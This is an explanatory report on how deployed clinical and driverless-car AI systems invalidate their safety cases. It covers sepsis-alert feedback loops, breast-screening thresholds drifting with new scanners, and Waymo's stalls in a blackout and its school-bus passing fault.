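The model has no technical defect here, and the central claim of a safety case, that patients come to less harm with the alerts than without them, is true. The false assumption is that a patient's later condition shows whether the alert was right. If the hospital uses the share of correct alerts as a safety performance indicator, the system can breach the limit by working well. Withdrawing the model in response would bring back the 20 cases.

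Preventing sepsis after an alert makes the alert look wrong, but it would not suddenly produce hundreds more alerts a day, so it does not explain what happened in April 2020.

A hospital can recognise a decline of this kind only if it records what staff did after each alert. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, suggest that apparently poor accuracy may be a sign of success if staff usually follow the model's recommendations. If staff mostly ignore the alerts, that explanation does not apply. These records are only suggestive, because staff may follow the recommendations mainly for patients who already look ill.

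A stronger test is to assign the model at random to some wards or hospitals and compare patients' health. In the example, there would be 50 cases of shock per 1,000 patients without the model and 30 with it, regardless of its measured accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials but acknowledge that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. They also recommend models that predict a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. These would avoid much of the problem, but they need good data on treatments, ideally from randomised trials.

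A model can also cause harm while its accuracy stays high. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. They die without ECMO, and the model appears to have been right. After retraining on these deaths, it predicts a 0% chance for the next such patient, even if ECMO has improved enough to save them.

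*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies mathematically which models have this effect. It also finds that when a model becomes worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment, the decline may be a sign that the model is helping patients. A hospital therefore needs to measure patients' health directly to know whether its safety claim holds.

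### Retraining on records the model has changed

An operator who sees accuracy fall may retrain the model on recent records. Lenert and colleagues caution that this may not be the best response when the model's own success caused the fall. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the consequences with data from 130,000 patients in two large hospital systems.

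In one simulation, researchers divided a hospital's intensive-care records into ten periods. They trained a model on one period to predict deaths and simulated its use in the next. To represent successful treatment, they changed some correctly predicted deaths to survivals. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

The researchers set the model's threshold to catch 90% of deaths. The lowest success rate they tested was averting 5% of correctly predicted deaths. After one retraining at that rate, on data that included patients who had looked likely to die but survived, the model's specificity (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) fell from 0.44 to 0.27. That would raise the number of false alarms per 1,000 survivors from 560 to 730.

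Averted deaths may not account for all of this loss, because the simulation also added deaths from neglect. It assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as low-risk died because staff relied on the rating. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model, the simulation would avert four or five deaths and add about four at the original specificity. Deaths among patients who seemed safe are hard to predict, so a model that must still catch 90% of all deaths has to flag many more people.

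This may explain why most of the loss in specificity occurred even at the lowest treatment success rate. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when treatment averted 5% of correctly predicted deaths, and to 0.41 when it averted half.

One model's success can also affect the training of another. In a second simulation, a hospital first used a model that predicted kidney injury, and preventing some of those injuries also prevented deaths. A model later trained to predict death had 8% to 15% lower specificity as a result. In a third simulation, the hospital used both models at once. When staff acted on one prediction, the patient's condition changed and the other prediction became outdated. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), which reports the version later published in a medical journal, each model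 reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies. They either gave the new model data on which patients staff had treated because of a prediction, or left those patients out of the training data. Both remedies helped, but neither fully restored performance. Both require the hospital to have recorded which predictions staff acted on. Without that record, retraining a model whose accuracy only appears to have fallen can make it less accurate.

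### The second version and muted alerts

In 2022 Epic released a second version of the sepsis model, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. More than 100 organisations still used the first version, which Michigan had paused.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, again including Michigan's. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so hospitals cannot safely copy each other's settings. At these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis.

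The study's definition of sepsis provides another way for alerts to affect their own measured accuracy. A case counts only if doctors ordered a culture of the patient's body fluids and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompts doctors to do both helps create the evidence that it was correct. This raises measured accuracy, whereas successful prevention lowers it. The researchers found that the rate of sepsis did not change after hospitals adopted the new version, which suggests that the switch added little bias of this kind. But all four health systems had previously used alerts from the first version, so the earlier rates may contain the same bias.

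Accuracy also depends on whether researchers evaluate the model once per hospital stay or at every prediction. Tuttle and colleagues ran the second version silently during 31,951 hospital stays, so its alerts could not affect care. It had an AUC of 0.86 when evaluated once per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, this method uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. For other patients, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, but those stays were usually much shorter, which left less time for false alarms.

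The researchers then judged the model every hour by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alarms for each correct alert rose from 6 to 24. This method is closer to what nurses experience, since they deal with each alert as it arrives.

Many hospitals reduce the burden by muting further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this in their 2026 validation, after finding that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues modelled an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than guessing. They think this is because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early in their stay, and the mute then hides a later alert that would have been correct.

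The figure of 0.53 may exaggerate the harm. If an alert sounds at noon and sepsis begins at six, the model's score may fall because of the muted hours in between, even though the nurse received a correct warning. The study is a preprint from one group of hospitals, which had not tuned the model to their patients. In the four health systems that had tuned it, the AUC for individual predictions was 0.75 to 0.85, counting sepsis within twelve hours and with no muting.

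A hospital that tests the model's scores and then mutes some of the alerts has not tested the system its nurses use. It can test that system by replaying stored scores under its own muting rule and counting how many patients with sepsis would still have had an alert in time for treatment.

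## Breast-screening AI in London and a threshold set on older data

In the winter of 2023–24, Google and its NHS partners tested a breast-screening model at two London services. Within about two weeks, it was flagging two to three times as many women as the human readers did. The model scores how suspicious each mammogram looks and recommends recalling the woman for further checks if the score exceeds a threshold, called the operating point. The researchers had set this threshold using mammograms from around 2016.

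Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, report this test and a larger one on stored images. The larger test used mammograms from 115,973 women at five British services, including the two in London. Most of the images dated from 2015 and 2016, and the records covered the next 39 months, long enough to include each woman's next screening. In London the model then ran silently on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, so its recommendations affected nobody's care. When the researchers saw the first recall rates, they raised the threshold at both services:

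| Share of women recalled | First human reader | AI | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older data, five services | 5.5% | 6.5% | 1.0 |
| Service 1, original threshold | 3.8% | 11.3% | 7.5 |
| Service 1, raised threshold | 4.7% | 6.7% | 2.0 |
| Service 2, original threshold | 5.3% | 12.3% | 7.0 |
| Service 2, raised threshold | 4.7% | 10% | 5.3 |

The 6.5% is only a rough baseline for London, because it averages five services that each had their own threshold.

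In live use, most of the extra women's mammograms would have gone to a panel, which in Britain settles disagreements between the two readers of a mammogram. Kelly and colleagues count one panel review as five ordinary readings. Five extra reviews per 100 women would therefore add the equivalent of 25 readings, a quarter of the 100 that the AI saves by replacing the second reader.

### Good ranking, wrong threshold

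Recalls nearly doubled while the area under the curve (AUC) stayed at 0.98. AUC measures how reliably cases with cancer rank above those without, so it depends only on the order of the scores. The recall rate is the share of women whose scores exceed the threshold. If something in the images raises every score by the same amount, the order and the AUC stay the same, but more women cross the threshold.

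Imagine 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer. The scores of each group follow a bell curve, and the curves are far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.98. Now raise every score by about a third of a standard deviation:

| | Healthy women recalled | Cancers recalled | Recall rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores and threshold | 575 | 73 | 6.5% | 0.98 |
| Higher scores, same threshold | 1,111 | 76 | 11.9% | 0.98 |
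| Higher scores, threshold raised equally | 575 | 73 | 6.5% | 0.98 |

The middle row closely resembles London, where the combined recall rate before the change was also about 11.9%. In this example, raising the threshold completely solves the problem.

But the London AUC covers only cancers found within three months through the human readers' recalls. In the older data, the model caught 91% of cancers found at screening, but only 54% when the researchers also counted cancers that appeared later. If the model had become worse at spotting cancers that people overlook, the London AUC would not have shown it.

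For the same reason, some of the AI's apparent false alarms may have been cancers. Nobody in London rechecked the cases that the AI had flagged and routine reading had passed. In Scotland, de Vries, Lip and colleagues had people recheck 1,345 such cases flagged by a different model, Mia, and 11 of those women had cancer (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026).

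### Newer patients or newer scanners

Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to newer scanners, changes in how people read mammograms, and a different mix of cases. The best evidence that the scanners contributed comes from the older data, where the model recalled 6.3% of women scanned on the Hologic Lorad Selenia but 10.9% of those scanned on its successor, the Selenia Dimensions. That difference existed years before 2023, so the patients screened that year cannot explain it.

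If the London services had gone from using only old machines to using only new ones, this difference would have added 4.6 points to the recall rate. The actual rise was about 5.4 points. The old machines had probably gone by then. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected data on 498 British machines in use between January 2023 and February 2024 and found seven models, none of which was the Lorad Selenia.

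The estimate is still uncertain because women scanned on the newer machines may have attended services with different thresholds. Breaking down the London recalls by scanner would be a more direct test. The attribution methods described earlier could then divide the rise between scanners and patients.

There is less evidence that the patients had changed. Their median age was 59 in both datasets, and screening found cancer in 0.76% of women in the older data and 0.79% in London. Even a doubled cancer rate would have added less than one percentage point to the recall rate. If harmless lumps that looked suspicious had been more common in London, the human readers would probably have recalled more women too.

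### Human readers as a comparison group

The human readers in London looked at the same women's mammograms as the AI, so their recall rate serves as a comparison. If the women had become more likely to need checks, both recall rates should have risen. A rise in the AI's rate alone suggests a cause that affects the AI but not human readers.

Kelly and colleagues remark that the shift also affected human readers. Their figures support this, but the human recall rate moved in the opposite direction, from 5.5% of women for first readers in the older data to between 3.8% and 5.3% in London. The change may have been largest at service 2, where the panel used to review every case that either reader flagged. Those cases came to 12.1% of women, so the two readers' individual rates must have averaged at least 6%. The first reader's rate at that service was 5.3% in London, and later 4.7%.

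The human readers had apparently become more reluctant to recall women while the AI recalled more. This makes a sicker population an unlikely explanation and strengthens the case that the scanners were responsible, but doesn't prove it. Readers can compare a mammogram with earlier ones, and they may change their habits in response to training or recall targets. If they became less willing to recall women just as more women had suspicious mammograms, the two changes could cancel out in their recall rate.

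A comparison group that adapts is also an unreliable benchmark for setting a threshold. The researchers aimed to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's, with a further limit on the panel's workload. At service 1, the AI ended at 6.7%, exactly two points above the first reader's 4.7%. But the first reader's rate had risen from 3.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Against that earlier rate, the limit would have been 5.8%, and the AI would have exceeded it. At service 2, the AI was still 5.3 points above the first reader, so the new threshold clearly missed the target.

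### A scanner upgrade in Scotland

NHS Grampian, the Scottish service where de Vries and colleagues worked, provides a cleaner test of how a scanner can affect Mia's recall rate. Between 2016 and 2020 the service used five Selenia Dimensions machines, and four of them received a software upgrade at different times. Mia would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women in a typical month before the upgrade, and between 24% and 39% afterwards.

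The jump on each machine followed that machine's own upgrade, so a change in the population is a poor explanation. Mia had not changed, and the first readers' specificity (the share of healthy women they did not flag) rose only from 95.1% to 95.6%. According to Mackenzie and colleagues, the upgrade altered the sharpness of the images in a way people could hardly see.

A replay test would have found nothing wrong, because the change was upstream of Mia, and *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes Mia's output as deterministic.

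Researchers dealt with the problem by setting separate thresholds for images from before and after the upgrade. On the cases kept for testing, Mia's recall rate was then 13.0%, compared with 48.3% at the manufacturer's preset threshold. The change would have spared about 16,000 of 45,444 women an unnecessary recall recommendation, but it also reduced the number of cancers caught from 298 to 277 out of 303. That was still more than the 261 the first readers caught, and the trade was probably a good one, but the recall rate alone would not have shown that Mia caught 21 fewer cancers.

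When de Vries and colleagues used Mia in the live service in 2023, they paused all changes to the scanners. The manufacturer had advised recalibrating Mia beforehand, but time and governance constraints prevented this. Mia recalled 14.6% of women, which may reflect ordinary variation or a scanner update made before the study began.

A screening service cannot pause upgrades indefinitely. Mackenzie and colleagues found up to seven software versions in use on a single scanner model, and they warn that some updates cannot be reversed. An operator who restores the approved version of the AI may therefore still be unable to restore the kind of images it was approved for.

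### When a new threshold is not enough

Recalibration works only if the model still ranks mammograms well. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied one commercial AI model to 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of scanner. The model flagged 23.5% of women scanned on Siemens machines but 5.0% of those scanned on Philips machines, using the same threshold for all three types.

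On the Philips machines, the model missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found, yet its 5% recall rate would look reassuring on a dashboard because it is close to a human reader's usual rate. When a threshold is set too low, as in London, staff notice the surge in recalls within days, but a threshold set too high causes missed cancers that don't show up on the dashboard.

Giving the Philips machines their own, lower threshold reduced the number of missed cancers only from 12 to eight. When Blum and colleagues also counted cancers diagnosed within a year of screening, the model caught 77% on the Philips machines and the radiologists caught 94%. These figures are based on few cancers, and the researchers chose the thresholds on the same data they used to test them, which probably makes the model look better than it is. They suspect that its training data included too few images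 from Philips machines, and they suggest that AI may not be usable with some scanners. If the model ranks cases badly, lowering the threshold enough to catch the missed cancers means recalling many more healthy women.

### A new version of the model

A change of model version can alter the ranking even when the images stay the same. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of a model called Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms, so any difference had to come from the software. They looked at which cases received the highest risk score, 10:

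| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations scoring 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers found at screening, scoring 10 | 642 of 737 | 689 of 737 |
| Cancers found between screenings, scoring 10 | 90 of 200 | 89 of 200 |
| AUC for cancers found at screening | 0.949 | 0.976 |

The new version is better on average, and an operator watching only the share of high scores would hardly notice the update. But 11 of the cancers found at screening lost their top score. Among cancers found between screenings, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it, so the total fell by only one even though the result changed for 47 women.

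If a supplier installed such an update without approval, the update would count as a technical defect by the definitions used here, even though accuracy had improved. The hospital could reinstall the old version, but to keep the new one it would need evidence about which cancers the new version misses.

### Whether a new threshold is a repair

The London model was running as designed, with the threshold its developers had chosen, so there was no defect to repair. Reinstalling it would have left the recall rate at about 12%. A safety case that relied on the 2016 threshold to give an acceptable recall rate in 2023 would therefore have been invalid.

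Raising the threshold changes the system's balance between missed cancers and false alarms. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* tested one model at two thresholds, one chosen to match the share of cancers that first readers caught and the other to match their specificity. The model ranked the mammograms identically in both cases, but each threshold would need a different safety claim.

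A safety case could instead specify a procedure for setting the threshold, and regulators can authorise some threshold changes in advance. A new threshold would then be routine maintenance, provided there was evidence that the procedure protected women from missed cancers. A rule based on recall rates does not provide that evidence. If only the healthy women's scores had risen in the imagined example, raising the threshold would bring the recall rate down to 6.4%, almost its original level, but the model would catch 67 of the 80 cancers instead of 73.

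### How long the evidence takes

To justify the new threshold, the operator has to measure how many cancers the model misses with it. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring this to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. The London study had only 73 such cancers across both thresholds. At that rate, 150 to 200 cancers would require 19,000 to 25,000 examinations, which would take four to five months at the study's pace. Checking each service or scanner model separately would take longer.

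Weekly figures are of little use for this. At a service that screens 400 women a week, a true recall rate of 6.7% will produce weekly rates anywhere from about 4% to 9% by chance. Comparing the AI with human readers on the same women removes some of this variation, but there are still too few cancers. With a prevalence of 0.79%, the service would find about three a week. If the share the model caught fell from 91% to 80%, the number it missed would rise from about one a month to two or three, which could also happen by chance.

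Cancers that appear between screenings take far longer to count. British women are screened every three years, so the 39-month follow-up for the last women in the London study will not end until May 2027. Even then, the study will probably be too small to measure precisely what share of these cancers the model flags in advance. At the rate in the older data, about 27 of its 9,266 women would develop cancer between screenings, and the model would have flagged about seven of them. Measuring that share to within five percentage points would take nearly 300 such cancers, or about 100,000 women.

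An operator can shorten the wait by testing the new threshold on stored images whose outcomes are already known. The images would have to come from services that adopted the newer scanners early, and the scanner software would have to match. The older data in the London study include 4,692 women scanned on the Selenia Dimensions. That would be a start, though at the study's overall cancer rate only about 80 of them would have had cancer. Until there is enough evidence, the service can keep two human readers for every mammogram and use the AI to add cases for review, as de Vries and colleagues did. A cancer that the AI misses then has the same chance of being found as before.

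## Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of a junction, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

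Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it may go, and that evening the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

### How remote assistance works

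In remote assistance, human agents respond to a driverless car's requests for help from a distance, without driving it. The agent sees live and recorded views from the car's cameras and a 3D map of what its sensors have detected. At a dark signal, the agent judges whether it is safe and appropriate for the car to go through the junction. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that the car waits until an agent has dealt with its request, which usually happens promptly.

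Waymo chose this caution. Its lawyer told the California Public Utilities Commission, in *Prehearing Conference* (2026), that the company had biased the procedure towards asking. A short wait is better than a crash, but asking makes each car's progress depend on how many other cars are asking at the same time.

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any given time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars around the time of the power cut, or roughly 36 cars per agent. Waymo gave the staffing figure in March 2026, and it may have been different in December.

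### The evening of 20 December

The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with the city's reply, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark, and for some hours the cars cope |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
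| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation climb well above the usual volume |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of incidents than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it manually after the rest. SFMTA calculates that there were up to 64 retrievals, and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, estimates at least 63. The filing's figure of 1,593 is a count of stops, nearly two per car, although SFCTA also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

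Waymo says that the total number of stops includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour, not only those at dark signals, so the number that were waiting for an agent is unknown. The city's records, which are incomplete because staff had more urgent work than writing reports, list 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo blocked a bus or other transit vehicle.

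Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. There had been a warning six months earlier, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls in one afternoon without getting an effective response.

### A queue with illustrative numbers

An example with illustrative numbers shows how a team that copes easily on most days can fall far behind. Suppose that 800 cars share 20 agents and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the team can give 40 answers a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a question every 40 minutes, so the team receives 20 questions a minute. If the questions arrive independently, a standard queueing formula predicts that only about one in 270 will have to wait for an agent.

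Then the power fails, and every car starts meeting dark signals. Each one now asks a question after every ten minutes of driving. With all 800 cars moving, there would be 80 questions a minute, twice as many as the team can answer. The queue grows until so many cars are standing still that the others ask only 40 questions a minute:

| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per moving car | One every 40 minutes | One every 10 minutes |
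| Questions per minute if all cars are moving | 20 | 80 |
| Answers the team can give per minute | 40 | 40 |
| Cars stationary, once the queue settles | About 10 | About 400 |
| Wait before an agent is free | Almost none | About 9.5 minutes |

The cars are sending questions four times as often, and half the fleet has stopped, even though the agents are working as fast as before and all their answers may be correct. On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, so they rarely all need it at once, but the power cut gives them all the same reason.

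The same team could handle a smaller emergency. If the outage reached only 80 of the 800 cars, the team would receive 26 questions a minute. If the company had only 100 cars and the outage reached them all, it would receive ten. This fits Waymo's statement that its procedure had been effective in earlier, smaller outages.

The problem is harder on real streets than in this example, because a stationary car also blocks the cars behind it. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. That is hard if remote assistance handles each car separately.

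Another possible explanation is that the cars stopped because the mobile network had failed. CBS News reported that they lost communication with their base. Waymo instead blames the volume of requests to its staff, and the surge in requests shows that many cars could still reach them. Both causes may have contributed. A network failure would also have affected many cars at once, but hiring more staff would not have helped the cars that couldn't reach them.

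### Why success at each junction hid the problem

Even if all 64 retrieved cars had got stuck at dark signals, Waymo's cars would have completed more than 99% of their attempted crossings. A car that waits ten minutes for an answer and then crosses correctly can count as a success. An operator who measured only how often the cars handled dark signals correctly would therefore have seen a good result throughout the evening.

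The missing measurements are how long the cars wait and how many are waiting at once. Waymo could have monitored both on ordinary days and compared them with what its staff could handle, as with the assumption monitors described earlier. It knew the size of its fleet and its team, so it could also have calculated the effect of a citywide blackout in advance.

Waymo's full safety case is not public, so its assumption about demand can only be inferred. The most likely assumption is that cars would need help rarely enough, and independently enough of one another, for agents to answer promptly. Waymo wrote that it had established the confirmation procedure during its "early deployment" and was now refining it to match its "current scale". This suggests that the assumption was reasonable for a small fleet and became false as the fleet grew, which could happen without any change to the cars. Scale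 of use is part of the operating context, but a list of permitted roads and weather would not include it.

The procedure also seems to rely on a stationary car being safe. Stopping is usually safe for the passengers, and one car stopped at a junction is mostly a nuisance, but it is dangerous for a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind the car. The chance of blocking an ambulance rises with the number of cars that stop.

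This looks like an invalidated safety case without a technical defect. It fits the test of restoring the approved system, since reinstalling the same software would have produced the same questions and the same queue. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon, also said that the cars' own software did not appear to have failed (The Business Journal, 2025). In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, he calls the incident an "operational management failure".

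If the agents count as part of the system and Waymo had specified a maximum response time, the delays were a defect in the narrow sense that they departed from the specification. The safety argument would still need repair, because the same number of agents serving the same fleet would miss the limit again in the next blackout.

### What Waymo changed

Suspending the service stopped new rides but did not immediately clear the streets. Waymo let passengers finish their trips where possible, told cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves. City officials were still trying to find out what was happening. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about blocked streets five times in three hours, and she did not confirm until 8:24 pm that all the locations were clear.

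Waymo then added a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer questions. It also set up an internal alert for spikes in questions about dark signals. This alert is close to a safety performance indicator for the assumption about demand, and had it been in place, it might have prompted a pause well before 5:55 pm. For emergencies in general, Waymo revised its procedures, gave its hotline staff more training, and introduced a way to prioritize the most urgent problems.

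In the illustrative example, if the software change halved the number of the cars' questions, the agents would still receive 40 a minute and have no slack, so long queues could still form. Cutting the questions by three quarters would restore the ordinary workload. But if the fleet then doubled to 1,600 cars with the same 20 agents, a blackout would again produce 40 questions a minute. The safety case therefore needs a limit on the number of cars per agent, and the company has to recalculate it as the fleet grows.

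Letting cars cross dark signals without asking an agent for confirmation also removes a check. Agents can be wrong, as one in Austin was about a school bus, but some of their answers presumably stop a car from making a mistake. To justify the change, Waymo would need to know how often agents' answers prevented mistakes at dark signals.

Experts disagreed about the remedy. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations, including a backup for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human involvement would make the cars safer. Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance said at the regulator's conference that he doubted any company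 could employ enough remote operators for an unexpected emergency.

One advantage of extra staff over better software is that people can answer questions nobody foresaw. The blackout update deals with questions about dark signals, but an earthquake would raise others about rubble, closed bridges and crowds in the road. In the same Cyprus Mail article, Koopman argued that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

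### What the regulators asked for

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless taxis are safe enough for public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. Both said they were looking into the outage. At the Commission's conference in January 2026, Waymo's lawyer claimed that even the number of stopped cars was a trade secret, but the company voluntarily disclosed it three weeks later.

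The city asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and to test those plans in joint exercises. The city has no power to impose such rules itself. At a hearing in March, city supervisors questioned Waymo's managers, who apologised but declined to say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more staff.

In May, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions, and in August they approved an expansion of the service. The Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records an objection from San Diego's transit agency, which cited the December outage and feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys. The staff ruled that this concern was outside their authority, partly because road safety is the DMV's responsibility.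 In September, Baker (2026) proposed rules to the Commission in *Track 1A Decision*. They cover matters such as permits and airports but have no section on emergency plans.

### The floods of November 2026

Storms in November 2026 gave some indication of whether Waymo had fixed its response to citywide emergencies in general or only to one kind of event. On 18 November heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and the mayor said that at least five Waymo cars had become stuck. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped at a flooded junction. After half an hour of failed attempts, staff remotely moved the car into the right-hand lane.

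The software update could not have prevented this, because marking a blackout region does not help a car handle a flooded street. Waymo already knew that floods were a problem, since one of its empty cars had driven into floodwater in San Antonio in April and ended up in a creek. The company recalled nearly 3,800 cars and, in May, paused its service in six cities, as AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports. Stopping at the edge of the water is safer than driving in, but a stopped car may still block the street.

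However, Waymo's handling of the emergency had improved. It had followed the storm for hours, reduced the number of cars on the road and stayed in touch with local emergency agencies before it paused the service at about 11 am. When the next storm approached, it suspended the service at 4 am on 23 November, after several days of talks with the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The five stuck cars were also far fewer than the 63 or more that people had to retrieve after the blackout. But the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and fewer cars were on the road this time.

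These pauses restrict the service to conditions that the safety argument can cover. They work when someone foresees the emergency and acts on the warning, which does not always happen even when the date is known in advance. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after the fireworks, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Human drivers get caught in such traffic too, but, as in the blackout, a single event immobilised many of the company's cars at once.

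An earthquake would come without a forecast, and it might strike while the whole fleet is on the road and take down the mobile network. Neither the blackout update nor a pause before a storm provides evidence about that case. The exercises the city asked for could provide evidence if Waymo simulated several hundred cars stopping at once and measured how long its staff took to clear a route for an ambulance.

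## Waymo cars and school buses after a software repair

On 17 November 2025, Waymo finished installing a software update that was supposed to prevent its driverless taxis from passing stopped school buses, but some of the taxis kept doing it. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus, is out.

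A year later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began examining whether the repair had worked. The timeline below relies mainly on two earlier NHTSA filings, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The school districts' counts come from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

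| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Atlanta's count of illegal passes begins; it reaches six by 11 November |
| 19 August | The school year starts in Austin, where bus cameras record 19 illegal passes by 14 November |
| 20 August | Waymo releases the software version with the fault, which most cars receive in mid-September |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report of a pass in Atlanta |
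| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the repair |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo in Austin passes a bus after a remote agent gives it a wrong answer |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006 on 2,895 vehicles |

### The fault Waymo repaired

Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out. The repair gives priority to staying stopped.

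This was a technical defect. An update made the cars break a rule they were supposed to follow, and engineers found the cause and corrected it within weeks. Waymo told NHTSA that the repair had passed validation before installation. The repair update included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, so even if violations fell afterwards, an outsider could not tell which change was responsible.

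In a letter on 5 November, Waymo told the Austin school district that updates were in place. The district counted five more violations after the letter and concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Those five violations are weak evidence against the repair because they all happened by 14 November, when Waymo was still installing it, so the cars involved may not have had it yet.

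Later violations are harder to dismiss. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that Waymo had received its 20th Austin citation by 1 December. The Texas Tribune (2026) put the total at 25 in early March, and Audacy reported another pass of a school bus on 25 March.

### Five possible explanations

Each explanation for the later violations requires different data to confirm it or rule it out:

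| Explanation | Data that would decide it |
|---|---|
| The repair was incomplete | Sensor recordings of the later violations, replayed through the repaired software to see whether it again calculates that the car is in the bus's way |
| The cars had a second fault | Logs of whether the software detected the bus, recognised its signals and drove on anyway |
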